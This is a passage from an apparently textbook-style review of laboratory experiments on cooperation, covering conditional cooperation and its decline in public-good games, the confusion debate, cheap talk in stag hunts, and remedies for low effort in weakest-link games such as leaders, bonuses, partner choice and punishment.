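The experiments described so far fix the value of working together in advance, but in most teams it grows as the members learn to work with one another. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* studies this with the three-round game described in the section on Nash equilibria, in which partners choose between a team task and a safe individual one and can pay 15 to raise the team's skill by b. More than 600 people played the game many times, with a new partner each time and different values of b.

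Most pairs coordinated on the team task, but they invested too little, and only 43% achieved the best possible result. The theory predicts this for selfish players who trust each other to choose the team task. In the last round with b = 10, for example, investing costs a player 15 and returns 10 to each player, so a selfish player keeps the money and free rides on the partner's investment, even though investing would leave the pair 5 better off. In some pairs, a player chose the individual task, in which case a partner who had invested got nothing back.

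People invested more when b was larger. Investment also seemed to work as a signal, since a player who has just paid 15 to improve the team probably intends to choose the team task.

Players' traits also predicted how well their team did. Before the main game, the players chose between safe and risky actions in seven ordinary stag hunts and took a test of judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes. Teams whose average score on the eyes test was one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to reach the best result. For the stag hunt score, the difference was about seven points. A test of abstract reasoning predicted very little. The researchers registered the first two predictions before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that they picked them afterwards from many possible patterns. The experiment did not change anyone's ability to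 read other people, so it cannot show that training this skill would improve a team.

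## Laboratory experiments on public goods: why contributions decline

In a linear public-good game, a player who cares only about money gives nothing, whatever the others do. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* covers 237 such games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Players nonetheless gave an average of 49% of their money in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, a pace that would bring them to about 27% by round ten. Zelmer's earlier meta-analysis of 27 studies and 711 groups, cited in the review *Aging and wisdom*, found an average contribution of 37.7%.

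The theory therefore predicts people's early contributions poorly, but its predictions improve with each round. Economists disagree about why contributions decline. Some think most players are willing to give if others do, and cut back when others give less than they expected. Others think many players misunderstand the game at first and slowly learn that giving loses them money. If players are disappointed cooperators, they are in much the same position as the rowers in the first section, and a credible assurance that others will give could help. It would do little for players who have learned that they earn more by keeping their money.

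### Measuring conditional cooperation

In ordinary play, a person's contribution depends on both their willingness to give and what they expect others to give. Someone who gives 5 tokens may always give 5, or may match others and expect them to give 5. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated the two by asking each player how much they would give at each possible average contribution by the others.

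They put 44 Zurich students into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and m was 0.4, so each token given returned 0.4 to every member. Before starting, all the students correctly answered ten questions about how the payoffs worked. Each student then chose how much to give without knowing what the others gave, and filled in a 21-entry table stating how much they would give if the other three gave 0 on average, if they gave 1, and so on up to 20.

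A die throw then picked one person in each group, whose table determined how much they gave, while the other three gave their single numbers. If those numbers were 4, 6 and 8, the average was 6, and the chosen person gave whatever they had entered in the table for 6. If that entry was 5, the group's total was 23, and the chosen person earned 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2. Entering 0 would have earned them 27.2. Any player's table could count, so a selfish player had good reason to enter 21 zeros. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

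Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave. Thirteen were free riders, who entered only zeros. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which their contributions rose until the others gave about 10 and then fell.

Only four conditional cooperators exactly matched what the others gave in every row. Of all conditional cooperators' entries, 11.9% were above an exact match, and the rest were equal to it or below it. Fischbacher and colleagues call this pattern "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias".

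Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the measurement with 140 students in the same city and got similar shares.

| Type of table | Fischbacher and colleagues, 44 people | Fischbacher and Gächter, 140 people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 50% | 55% |
| Free rider | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped | 14% | 12% |
| Other | 7% | 10% |

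The pattern also appears outside Zurich. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They reclassified everyone under one scheme because the replications had not always sorted people into types by the same criteria. Conditional cooperation was still the most common type and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. *Are people conditionally cooperative*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records a replication in Russia by Herrmann and Thöni (2009), which found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of the other types.

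In the terms of the first section, each table is a reaction function. But Gudmundsson and Hougaard point out that the experimenters never play the tables against each other. They apply one table to three fixed contributions, so there is always exactly one outcome. If four tables that exactly match the others' contributions were played against each other, any common contribution from 0 to 20 would be consistent with them.

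### How matching unravels

A single free rider can lower the contributions of everyone who matches the group's average. Suppose three members of a group of four give 10 tokens each in the first round, and the fourth never gives anything. The average is 7.5. If the three match that average in the next round, the new average is about 5.6, and one round later it is about 4.2. Their contributions fall by a quarter every round because a quarter of the group gives nothing. In a group of eight with one free rider, they would fall by an eighth.

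The speed also depends on what people match. The table shows the gift of each player who matches, in tokens.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free rider; the rest match last round's group average | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| One free rider; the rest match the average of the other three | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| One free rider; the rest match the lowest gift | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
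| No free rider; everyone gives 80% of last round's average | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| No free rider; everyone matches exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Players who match the lowest contribution drop to zero at once, as they would in a weakest-link game. Players who match the average lower their contributions gradually, which is the pattern experimenters usually see. If the free rider starts giving what the others give in round five, contributions stay at about 3.2 instead of recovering, because nobody has a reason to raise theirs first.

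In the fourth row, the group ends up giving very little even though it has no free riders. Everyone is willing to give if the others do, but each wants to give slightly less than the others.

### Imperfect matching in the laboratory

Fischbacher and Gächter wanted to know which of these mechanisms operates in real groups. Their 140 students filled in contribution tables and played ten rounds of the ordinary game, with the order reversed in half of the sessions. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so players had little reason to build a reputation. In each round, players also guessed the average contribution of the other three and earned a little extra for a good guess.

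The researchers could predict a person's contribution from their table and their guess about what the others would give. Someone whose table has 4 in the row for 6, and who expects the others to give 6, would be predicted to give 4. Contributions and guesses fell in all six sessions, and contributions were almost always below the guesses.

People adjusted their expectations slowly. The estimated rule was

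new guess = 0.415 × (what the others gave last round) + 0.569 × (own last guess) + 0.118.

Someone who had expected 10 and saw the others give 6 would therefore expect about 8.3 next time. The rule did not change noticeably between the first five rounds and the last five. Players' contributions lay between the amounts in their tables and their guesses of what the others would give, so they were somewhat more generous in the repeated game than in their tables. In later rounds their contributions moved closer to the tables. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that early on some players were trying to encourage the others, even though they would soon be in a new group.

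The researchers then simulated the ten rounds, starting from the real first-round choices, which averaged 8 tokens. By changing one assumption at a time, they could see which part of people's behaviour caused the decline.

| How simulated players give | They expect exactly what happened last round | They adjust expectations slowly, as real players did |
|---|---|---|
| They match their expectation exactly | Stays at 8 | Stays close to 8 |
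| They use their own tables | Falls much faster than in real groups | Follows the real groups closely |
| They all use the average table | Falls quickly, then levels off | Close to the real groups, but levels off near the end |

Contributions fell only when players gave less than they expected others to give. When simulated players gave exactly what they expected of others, the estimated rule for how they formed those expectations kept contributions almost constant. Even on Fischbacher and Gächter's most pessimistic reading of the estimates, the rule could account for a drop of at most 14% over the nine remaining rounds. Players lowered their expectations slowly, which made the fall more gradual.

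Differences between people mattered surprisingly little. The average table in these data is roughly

own gift = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average gift of the others).

If four identical people followed this rule and expected each round to repeat the last, they would give 8, then 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and level off at about 1.7. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders speed up the decline but are not necessary for it.

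The average table includes the zeros of the free riders, the 23% who entered only zeros. Excluding them would raise the slope only to about 0.55, still far below 1, and the remaining people's gifts would still fall from 8 towards about 2.8. Imperfect matching is therefore enough to cause most of the decline, and free riders help to explain why gifts keep falling in the last rounds.

### When fairness creates several equilibria

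None of this explains why someone would match in the first place. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal payoffs. In a group of four, a player's satisfaction is

own payoff − (α/3) × (total amount by which others are ahead) − (β/3) × (total amount by which the player is ahead of others).

α measures how much the player minds earning less than others, and β how much they mind earning more. The model assumes that β is below 1 and at most α, so nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. In the linear public-good game everyone gets the same return from the pot, so payoffs differ only when contributions differ.

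Suppose m is 0.4 and all four members give the same amount. A player who alone gives one token less gains a net 0.6 tokens but ends up one token ahead of each of the other three, which lowers the player's utility by 3 × β/3 = β. The player is therefore no better off giving less if β is at least 0.6. A player who gives one token more loses 0.6 tokens and also falls behind the other three, which lowers utility by another α. If all four members have a β of at least 0.6, every common contribution from 0 to 20 tokens is an equilibrium. If they cared only about their own money, the game would have one equilibrium, but with these preferences it has many, as a weakest-link game does.

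The result does not depend on this particular formula. Wolff (2017) notes that in a group of two perfect conditional cooperators, both contribute the same fraction of what they have in every equilibrium without randomising.

High contributions are much harder to sustain than low ones. If α and β are both 0.9, a player who alone gives less than the group loses 0.3 per token of difference, while one who alone gives more loses 1.5. The ratio of these losses is the same as in a weakest-link game with an effort cost c of about 0.83, where equilibrium-selection theories based on the nc threshold predict the lowest effort for any group size.

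Now let one member be a known free rider, meaning someone whose β is below 0.6 and who therefore gives nothing whatever the others do. Could the other three keep giving? Consider whoever gives the most. By giving one token less, she keeps 0.6 and narrows the gap behind the free rider, which is worth α/3 to her. At worst the other two are giving as much as she is, so that she moves ahead of both, and that costs 2β/3. She stays only if

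0.6 + α/3 ≤ 2β/3.

In the Fehr-Schmidt model of inequity aversion, when four players each get back 0.4 (m) of every unit contributed and one is a known free rider, zero contribution is the only equilibrium, however much the other three care about fairness. The player who gives the most would keep giving only if β, her dislike of being ahead, were 1.8 or more, because α, her dislike of being behind, is at least as large as β. The model caps β at 1, so she always gains by cutting back, and so does whoever then gives the most, until nobody gives anything.

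With a higher return, some players can keep contributing alongside a free rider, even though they dislike earning less than he does. At m = 0.8, a player loses only 0.2 by contributing a token, and the condition becomes 0.2 + α/3 ≤ 2β/3. Three players with α = β = 0.7 meet it, since the left side is about 0.43 and the right side about 0.47.

If 23% of people are free riders, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's data, about 65% of random groups of four contain at least one. Players don't know at first whether their own group does, so fair-minded people may reasonably give something in the first round and stop when they see that others gave little or nothing. The model can therefore account for contributions that start high and then decline.

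The model fits the contribution tables less well. If the other three players all give the same amount, it implies that a player will either match them or give nothing, depending on whether β is above 0.6. But only four of the 44 students in 2001 matched exactly in every row, and most conditional cooperators gave something but less than the others' average. Some of them may have assumed that the average in each row came from unequal contributions and aimed for one of the lower ones. The model by itself does not produce the steady self-serving shortfall that drives the simulations.

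### Confusion as a rival explanation

Gächter's *Conditional Cooperation* (2007) surveys evidence that errors matter as well as motives. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) separated the two in an experiment and found that errors were important and explained why contributions usually decline. Burton-Chellew and West go much further with their "confused learners" account, in which players begin uncertain or mistaken about what giving costs them, care mainly about their own money, and gradually learn from their payoffs to give less.

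Replacing the other group members with computers tests this idea, because a participant cannot be fair or generous to a computer. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) told each participant that the other group members were computers whose contributions did not depend on the participant's actions. According to Burton-Chellew and West, early studies of this kind estimated that around 50% of participants were confused.

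The same test casts doubt on the contribution table. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), people filled in tables for a game with computers and fell into the same types as people playing with other people.

In another experiment, which Burton-Chellew and West published in 2013, some participants put money into a "black box" that returned an amount set by a formula, and did not know that other people were involved. They contributed about as much as players of the ordinary game, Live Science reported.

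### Learning from one's own payoffs

If players learn by trial and error, the speed of the decline should depend on how easily they can see the cost of giving in their payoffs. Usually this is hard because other players' contributions change at the same time. Suppose a player in a group of four, with m at 0.4, raises her gift from 5 to 15 tokens, at a net cost of 6. If the other three raise their total from 20 to 40 in the same round, she gets 8 more from them, so her payoff rises by 2 and she may conclude that giving pays.

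Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence as the share of the possible range of payoffs that depends on the player's own choice:

influence = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m × (n − 1)).

It is 33% in this example and would be 12% in a group of twelve. They predicted faster declines in smaller groups and where m is lower, because influence is greater there.

The first test of this was a new black box experiment at Oxford, in which 216 participants could put up to 20 virtual coins into the box in each of 16 rounds. The instructions described the output as partly fixed and partly due to chance, but the "chance" part actually came from other participants' inputs. In groups of three with m at 0.4, where influence is 43%, inputs fell from 46% to 15% of the coins. In two other versions, where influence was 11% or 12%, inputs were still just over 50% at the end. People who don't know they are in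 a public goods game can therefore produce the typical decline, but only when the payoffs are informative enough.

In the 237 published games, contributions also declined faster where influence was greater. Influence explained the differences between games better than several models in which players care about fairness or about the benefit to the group.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. As the theory section showed, a threat to stop giving can sustain full contribution if the chance of another round is at least d = (1 − m)/((n − 1)m). Influence equals d/(1 + d), so the two measures rank all games in the same order. The games in which players learn fastest from their payoffs are therefore also those in which they have least to gain from keeping cooperation going. Burton-Chellew and West's main analysis controlled for whether groups stayed together and whether players knew which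 round was the last, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Their fairness models also assume that the share of conditional cooperators is the same whatever n and m are, since stable types would otherwise mean little. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, tastes are stable, but a person gives only if β is at least 1 − m. More people should therefore cooperate when m is high, and contributions should decline less, even if no one is confused about the game.

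Two of their other results are harder to explain by fairness. In ten games with 255 participants, m was above 1, so giving everything was best for the giver as well as the group, but players began by giving 66% on average. Spite could explain some of that shortfall, but generosity can't, and a selfish player who understood the game would have given everything. Influence also had less effect on the speed of decline when players could see their groupmates' payoffs, as we would expect if people can learn from others what they can't easily learn from their own results.

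In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) varied the information shown to 616 participants in Switzerland. Contributions fell most when players saw their own payoffs, regardless of whether they also saw what their groupmates gave. More than half of the participants said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves.

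### Replies to the confusion account

In 1988 James Andreoni stopped a public-good game after contributions had fallen and then restarted it, and contributions recovered. Learning alone does not easily explain this, because players who had learned that giving loses money should have kept their money after the restart. Conditional cooperators, however, might well treat the restart as a chance to try again.

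Fischbacher and Gächter's data also fit poorly with the learning explanation. In half of their sessions, participants filled in the contribution tables after ten rounds of play instead of before. If those rounds had taught people that giving doesn't pay, many more of them should have entered only zeros. Eighteen did so after playing and 14 did so before, and the tables as a whole did not differ significantly.

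*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also gave some players limited information and compared them with players of the standard game. Simple learning could not produce the dynamics that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. This conflicts with the Oxford black box result. However, the Oxford decline was steep in only one of three versions, so the choice of payoffs may explain part of the disagreement.

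In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tried to remove confusion by telling only some participants which strategy would earn the most for themselves and which would earn the most for the group. The information made no statistically significant difference to participants' contribution tables, their contributions over repeated rounds or their beliefs, so Granulo and colleagues think ignorance of the best strategy is unlikely to explain the usual pattern.

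Guangrong Wang and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024. Participants had to answer a quiz correctly before they could play, and afterwards only 2.5% in one study and 4% in another misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in the second study got a different question wrong. It asked whether a player's most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others give, which it doesn't. Some participants may have thought that their choice could influence the others within the same round, a mistake the quiz didn't test for. Participants also gave more when the computer players gave more.

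*Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) adds that Wang's team had no comparison group with fewer control questions, so its studies cannot show that better instruction removed the confusion. *Reply to Strømland et al* (Wang, Li and colleagues) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (Wang and colleagues) maintain that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

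People may also match a computer's contributions out of habit, because they match other people in daily life, even though doing so makes no sense in the game. They would be mistaken about the computer but not necessarily about people. The computer tests show that giving more when others give more does not prove a concern for fairness, but they do not show that people who match each other lack this concern.

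In the largest sample in this dispute, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström tested 2,042 participants who had all passed quiz questions, and about 40% still answered a comprehension question wrongly. According to Strømland and colleagues, confusion substantially affected how those participants divided into types. The 50% to 55% of participants classified as conditional cooperators in the Zurich tables therefore probably include some who would fill in a different table if they understood the game, even though all of them had passed ten control questions.

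## Laboratory experiments on getting groups out of low effort

Groups that play a weakest-link game without communicating often fall to the lowest effort, and contributions to a public good usually shrink from round to round. Experimenters have tried to stop this by changing what players expect of one another, what they earn, who is in the group, or what happens to people who hold back. Most introduce the remedy in the first round to test whether it prevents low effort. A few let effort fall first and then try to raise it, which is harder.

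### Aumann's argument about promises

If two people hold back only because each doubts the other, it ought to be enough for them to say "I'll work". Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending one costs nothing and commits nobody. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in some stag hunts a promise to work tells the listener nothing. His example has these payoffs, with the first player's payoff first in each cell:

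| | Second player works | Second player withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **First player works** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **First player withholds** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Joint effort is an equilibrium, because a player who withholds while the partner works gets 8 instead of 9. But working is the better choice only if the partner's chance of working is above 7/8.

Suppose Rosa promises Sam that she will work. If she keeps the promise, she gets 9 if he works and 0 if he doesn't. If she withholds effort, she gets 8 if he works and 7 if he doesn't. She wants him to work either way, so she would make the same promise in both cases, and Sam cannot tell from it what she will do.

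The argument works only if a player who withholds effort earns more when the partner exerts effort (the 8) than when the partner also withholds it (the 7). In the stag hunt in *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), a player who withholds gets 800 points whatever the partner does, so someone who plans to withhold gains nothing by lying about it.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin wrote in 1996 that they took Aumann's argument seriously but still expected talk to help. If Sam believes Rosa's promise to work and works himself, she does best by keeping it, because she gets 9 instead of 8. Farrell had suggested earlier that it matters whether she decides what to do before or after she speaks. He found Aumann's argument compelling if she decides first, but was less sure if she speaks first.

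### Messages between two players

Cooper and colleagues had people play their stag hunt for 22 rounds. Over the last 11 rounds, pairs without messages never reached joint effort. Pairs reached it 53% of the time when one player could announce a plan, and 90% of the time when both could. One-way messages may be less effective than two-way messages because the speaker still doesn't know whether the listener believed the announcement.

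Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument by changing the payoffs slightly. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds with a new partner each time. Some played the game from Cooper and colleagues, and others played an Aumann-type game in which withholding effort paid 900 if the partner worked and 700 if not. In both games, joint effort paid each player 1,000 and lone effort paid nothing. In half of the sessions, both players announced their plans before choosing. The average earnings in the table are calculated from the percentages.

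| | Withholding always pays 800 | Withholding pays 900 or 700 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both worked, no messages** | 2% | 5.5% |
| **Both worked, with messages** | 70% | 18.5% |
| **Only one worked, no messages** | 30% | 27% |
| **Only one worked, with messages** | 13.5% | 47% |
| **Average earnings, no messages** | 684 | 649 |
| **Average earnings, with messages** | 886 | 638 |

Promises to work were about equally common in both games. When both players had promised, more than 96% kept their word in the game with the fixed safe payoff, but fewer than half did in the Aumann-type game. Messages slightly lowered players' earnings in the Aumann-type game, because more of them ended up working alone.

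The Aumann-type game is also a little riskier, because effort's basin of attraction is 0.125 instead of 0.2. Coordinating on effort might therefore have been harder even if every promise had been equally sincere. But people played the two games almost identically without messages, so the difference probably comes from how much they trusted the promises.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found almost the opposite. Students in Barcelona played in pairs, and one player wrote down which action they intended to take for the other to read before choosing. In all three stag hunts, a player who planned to withhold effort had a reason to lie. Yet pairs reached joint effort 86% of the time, compared with between 13% and 21% without messages. Joint effort was about as common in the riskiest of the three games, whose basin of attraction is 0.125, the same as in the Manchester game.

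In Barcelona, one player in each pair wrote a message by hand, while in Manchester both players typed, and neither experiment shows whether these differences explain the gap. A further test in Barcelona supports Farrell's suggestion about timing. When senders had to record their action before writing the message, play was much closer to that of pairs who could not communicate.

### Messages in larger groups

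In the Texas weakest-link game of Van Huyck and colleagues, a player who plans the lowest effort earns the same whatever the others do and so has no reason to promise more, which makes Aumann's objection weaker there than in his own example. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, used the Texas payoffs and let all group members announce their intended efforts before choosing. These groups reached the highest effort more readily than groups that could not communicate. People often did what they had announced, although the announcements were not always unanimous.

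The gains from communication depend on the messages being cheap and clear, according to research reviewed in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015). Devetag and Ortmann's survey adds that advice from earlier players works better when it is good and when everyone knows that everyone has received it. A player who reads good advice in private does not know whether the others have read it.

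### Leaders who speak or act first

A leader could remove the need for a group to agree. In a 2001 experiment by Weber and colleagues, a leader read out a statement after the second round urging everyone to coordinate. The statement worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, had groups of four play the Texas game for ten rounds. In some groups, one player chose an effort publicly before the other three. Average earnings per round, out of a possible 1.30, were 0.69 without a leader, 0.74 with a randomly chosen leader and 0.80 with a volunteer (whoever chose first). The difference between random leaders and volunteers was not statistically significant. Groups of three without a leader earned more than either, at 0.87.

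Followers usually responded to a good example. When the leader gave 7, followers gave 5.5 on average, compared with 3.0 for players in leaderless groups of four. But leaders gave 7 in only about a third of rounds and gave 1 in about a quarter. Cartwright and colleagues attributed low effort mainly to the leaders.

Dong and colleagues chose a harsher game, with groups of four and efforts from 0 to 40. A player's payoff was

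200 + 6 × (smallest effort in the group) − 5 × (own effort).

The effort cost c is therefore 5/6. Compared with everyone giving 0, a player who gives 40 gains 40 points if the other three also give 40 and loses 200 if even one gives nothing. Giving 40 raises the player's expected earnings only if the chance that all three others give 40 is above 5/6. If they decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to do so.

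After ten rounds without a leader, 32 of the 35 groups in these sessions had a minimum effort of 0. The experimenters then gave most of the failed groups a leader, who either suggested an effort level or chose their own effort first. Average effort rose to about 14 in the next round, more than in failed groups that restarted without a leader, but it soon fell. Every group that was stuck in round 10 was stuck again in round 20. Groups that had a leader from the first round did better, although only 30% to 40% of them kept their minimum effort above 0.

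Dong and colleagues also asked followers what they would do after each possible suggestion or action by the leader. A sizeable minority always chose 0. One such person in a group makes a leader's effort useless, and the leaders would not have earned more by setting a better example. So blaming the leaders is more convincing in the milder game than in the harsher one.

Leaders in these experiments could only name a number or choose one. In a 2014 experiment by Brandts and colleagues, leaders who could write freely to their groups did raise effort. Unlike a number, a written message lets a leader explain why everyone gains from high effort and why one person's low effort would spoil it.

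### Shared identity

People may work harder for colleagues they feel attached to. In Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, each player puts a weight α on the partner's payoff and 1 − α on their own. In a weakest-link game both partners receive the full value of the group minimum, so α doesn't change what that is worth to a player. But the player bears the cost of their own effort alone, and it now counts for less. The effective cost of a unit of effort is

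c × (1 − α).

For a pair, the potential function favours high effort when this is below 1/2. If c is 0.75, α has to be above 1/3.

Chen and Chen tested this on 216 people at the University of Michigan, using the game and the high effort cost from Goeree and Holt's experiment, in which effort had fallen. Participants drew red or green cards that put them in groups of six, then played 50 rounds in pairs that changed every round. In some sessions, each group first spent ten minutes chatting online about which of two artists had painted a pair of pictures.

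The colours alone had no significant effect on effort. In sessions where people also solved the painting problem together and then played only with their own colour, average effort was about 24 units higher than the 139 in the control sessions, on a scale from 110 to 170. Effort moved towards the maximum in all three of these sessions. People who chatted with their own colour but played with the other one did no better than the controls.

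Meeting the same people more often may explain some of the gain, since players who met only their own colour had five possible partners and the controls had eleven. But it is unlikely to be the main reason, because players matched with the other colour had only six possible partners and did not improve.

### Temporary bonuses

In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) designed the harsh game that Dong and colleagues later used. They let groups sink to low effort and then raised the value of each unit of the group minimum from 6 points to 8, 10 or 14, while each unit of effort still cost 5. Effort rose, but the larger increases raised it no more than the smallest. When they later cut the bonus, groups that had reached higher effort mostly stayed there.

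| Value of a unit of the minimum | Effort cost c | n × c for a group of four | Chance that all three others will follow must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 3.3 | 83% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 14 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 36% |

Even the largest bonus leaves nc above 1, so the potential function favours the lowest effort in every row. The table also suggests that larger bonuses should have worked better, but they didn't. The bonus may have worked mainly by giving players a public occasion to try again, after which each could see that the others were trying too.

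The large groups in Texas, by contrast, fell back to low effort once effort stopped being free. Group size is one likely reason. Another is that players in Texas couldn't tell from a colleague's high effort, chosen when it was free, what that colleague would do when it was costly. In Brandts and Cooper's game, high effort was risky even while the bonus lasted, so anyone who chose it showed the rest of the group that they would accept some risk.

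Even in small groups, bonuses have improved coordination but not perfected it. Dong and colleagues note that bonuses also tend to raise efficiency less than communication does. The advantage of a bonus over a permanent scheme that removes the low-effort equilibrium is that an employer may be able to stop paying the bonus.

### Growing a group slowly

Small groups coordinate far better than large ones, so Weber (2006) started with small groups and gradually added members who knew the group's history (*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*).

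When twelve strangers start together, each must trust eleven others at once. If one newcomer joins eleven people who have chosen effort level 7 for many rounds, each existing member has to worry only about the newcomer. The newcomer has seen their past choices and can be fairly sure of them.

*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports that Weber's slow-growth method reliably kept groups of up to nine above the lowest effort, though rarely at the highest. About a third of the groups that reached twelve members sometimes achieved the highest effort. The method suits new organisations better than existing ones, because a large group that has already failed would first have to split up and start again.

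### Paying or bidding to take part

Someone who pays to join a game shows that they expect it to go well. In the Texas game, everyone earns 110 points a round if all give 5, 120 if all give 6 and 130 if all give 7. A player who pays 115 to play a round loses money unless the group minimum is at least 6, so the others can guess that this player plans to give at least 6. In 1993 Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned the right to play a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort. Groups moved towards the best equilibrium, which they had never done without an auction.

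The weakest-link game is less forgiving of low effort. In *Bidding with money or action plans?* (Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia, 2016), eight people competed in each round for four places in the game. The experiment took place in Novosibirsk and Hawaii. The table covers players who had not yet tried another way of filling the places.

| How players got a place | Average minimum effort | Average payoff from the game, in points |
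|---|---|---|
| No competition, fixed groups of four | 2.79 | 80 |
| Lottery | 3.11 | 77 |
| Auction | 4.28 | 91, minus an average price of 112 |
| Highest promised effort, which winners could then change | 5.33 | 103 |

The auction raised minimum effort, though the difference from the fixed groups was only weakly significant. The winners paid more to enter than they earned in the game, losing about 20 points a round on average, so they would have done better by staying out. An organiser who keeps the entry fees might still be satisfied, but players who know about these losses would have reason to bid less.

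Promises of effort were free and non-binding, and the four players who promised the most won places. Every player promised 7 in every round, as Aumann would have expected, because anyone who wanted a place had to promise 7 regardless of how much effort they planned to make. Two of the five groups still treated the promises as sincere and settled at an effort of 7, while effort in the other three varied and stayed lower. When promises were binding, minimum effort averaged 6.97.

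### Choosing partners

In most weakest-link experiments, players can protect themselves from a low-effort colleague only by reducing their own effort. Riedl and colleagues also let players choose each round whom to work with, and two players worked together only if both wanted to. Each player's earnings were the usual Texas payoff, calculated using the lowest effort among the player and their partners, and then multiplied by the share of the other group members they worked with.

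Suppose seven members of a group of eight choose an effort of 7 and the eighth chooses 1. If everyone works with everyone, each of the seven earns 10. If the seven exclude the eighth, each keeps six of seven possible partners and earns 6/7 × 130, or about 111. The excluded player earns nothing instead of 70.

Weakest-link games are usually harder for larger groups, but in this one a player in a larger group loses less by excluding a low-effort partner. With 24 members, dropping one partner reduces a player's earnings by only a twenty-third of the full payoff, and a player with 22 high-effort partners earns about 124.

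Groups played for 30 rounds, either in fixed groups or with free choice of partners. The averages below cover all 30.

| | 8 players, fixed | 8 players, choosing | 24 players, fixed | 24 players, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average effort** | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| **Average minimum effort** | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| **Earnings as a share of the maximum** | 61% | 88% | 48% | 78% |

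Choosing partners raised earnings by 45% in groups of eight and by 64% in groups of 24, although only three groups of 24 played each version. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) report a gain of about 50% in the journal version of the study.

In the early rounds, high performers excluded low performers. When a player put in less effort than a partner and the least among that partner's contacts, the partner excluded them in 38.5% of cases. After such exclusions, about 72% of the excluded players raised their effort, and most still wanted to work with the person who had excluded them. In the groups of 24, only 59% of possible partnerships were active in the third round, but at least 97% were active from the eleventh round on. By then nearly everyone was choosing an effort of 7, and exclusion was no longer needed.

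In groups of eight, about half of the exclusions lowered the excluder's own earnings in that round. This resembles paying to punish someone, and these players may have hoped that the excluded person would improve. The 2016 version also reports that free choice of partners raised efficiency even when exclusion did not materially hurt the excluded player, so lost earnings may not be the only reason people reform.

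Theory did not predict this success. When the researchers applied the method of counting rare mistakes to their game, it again predicted the lowest effort, with everyone working with everyone. However, the design made exclusion easy, because players could see every member's past efforts and a group that lost a member produced less but kept working. An airline, by contrast, cannot exclude its fuel team and send out a partly fuelled aircraft.

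### Punishment

Players who cannot remove a colleague may still be able to punish low effort. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this in linear public-good games with groups of four, 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. In some rounds, players could see what each groupmate had given and pay to reduce that person's earnings. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings from the round by 10%, and the first point a player gave to a target cost 1 token.

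Suppose three members give all 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing. The free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the others earn 24 each. If each of the three spends a token on one punishment point, the free rider loses 30% of 44, or 13.2, and ends up with 30.8, which is less than the 32 they would have earned by giving all 20 tokens.

The punishment has cost the group 16.2 tokens in total. If the free rider then gives 20 in every round, the group earns 12 more per round and recovers the cost in two rounds. Each punisher recovers their token in the first of these rounds, when their earnings rise from 24 to 32.

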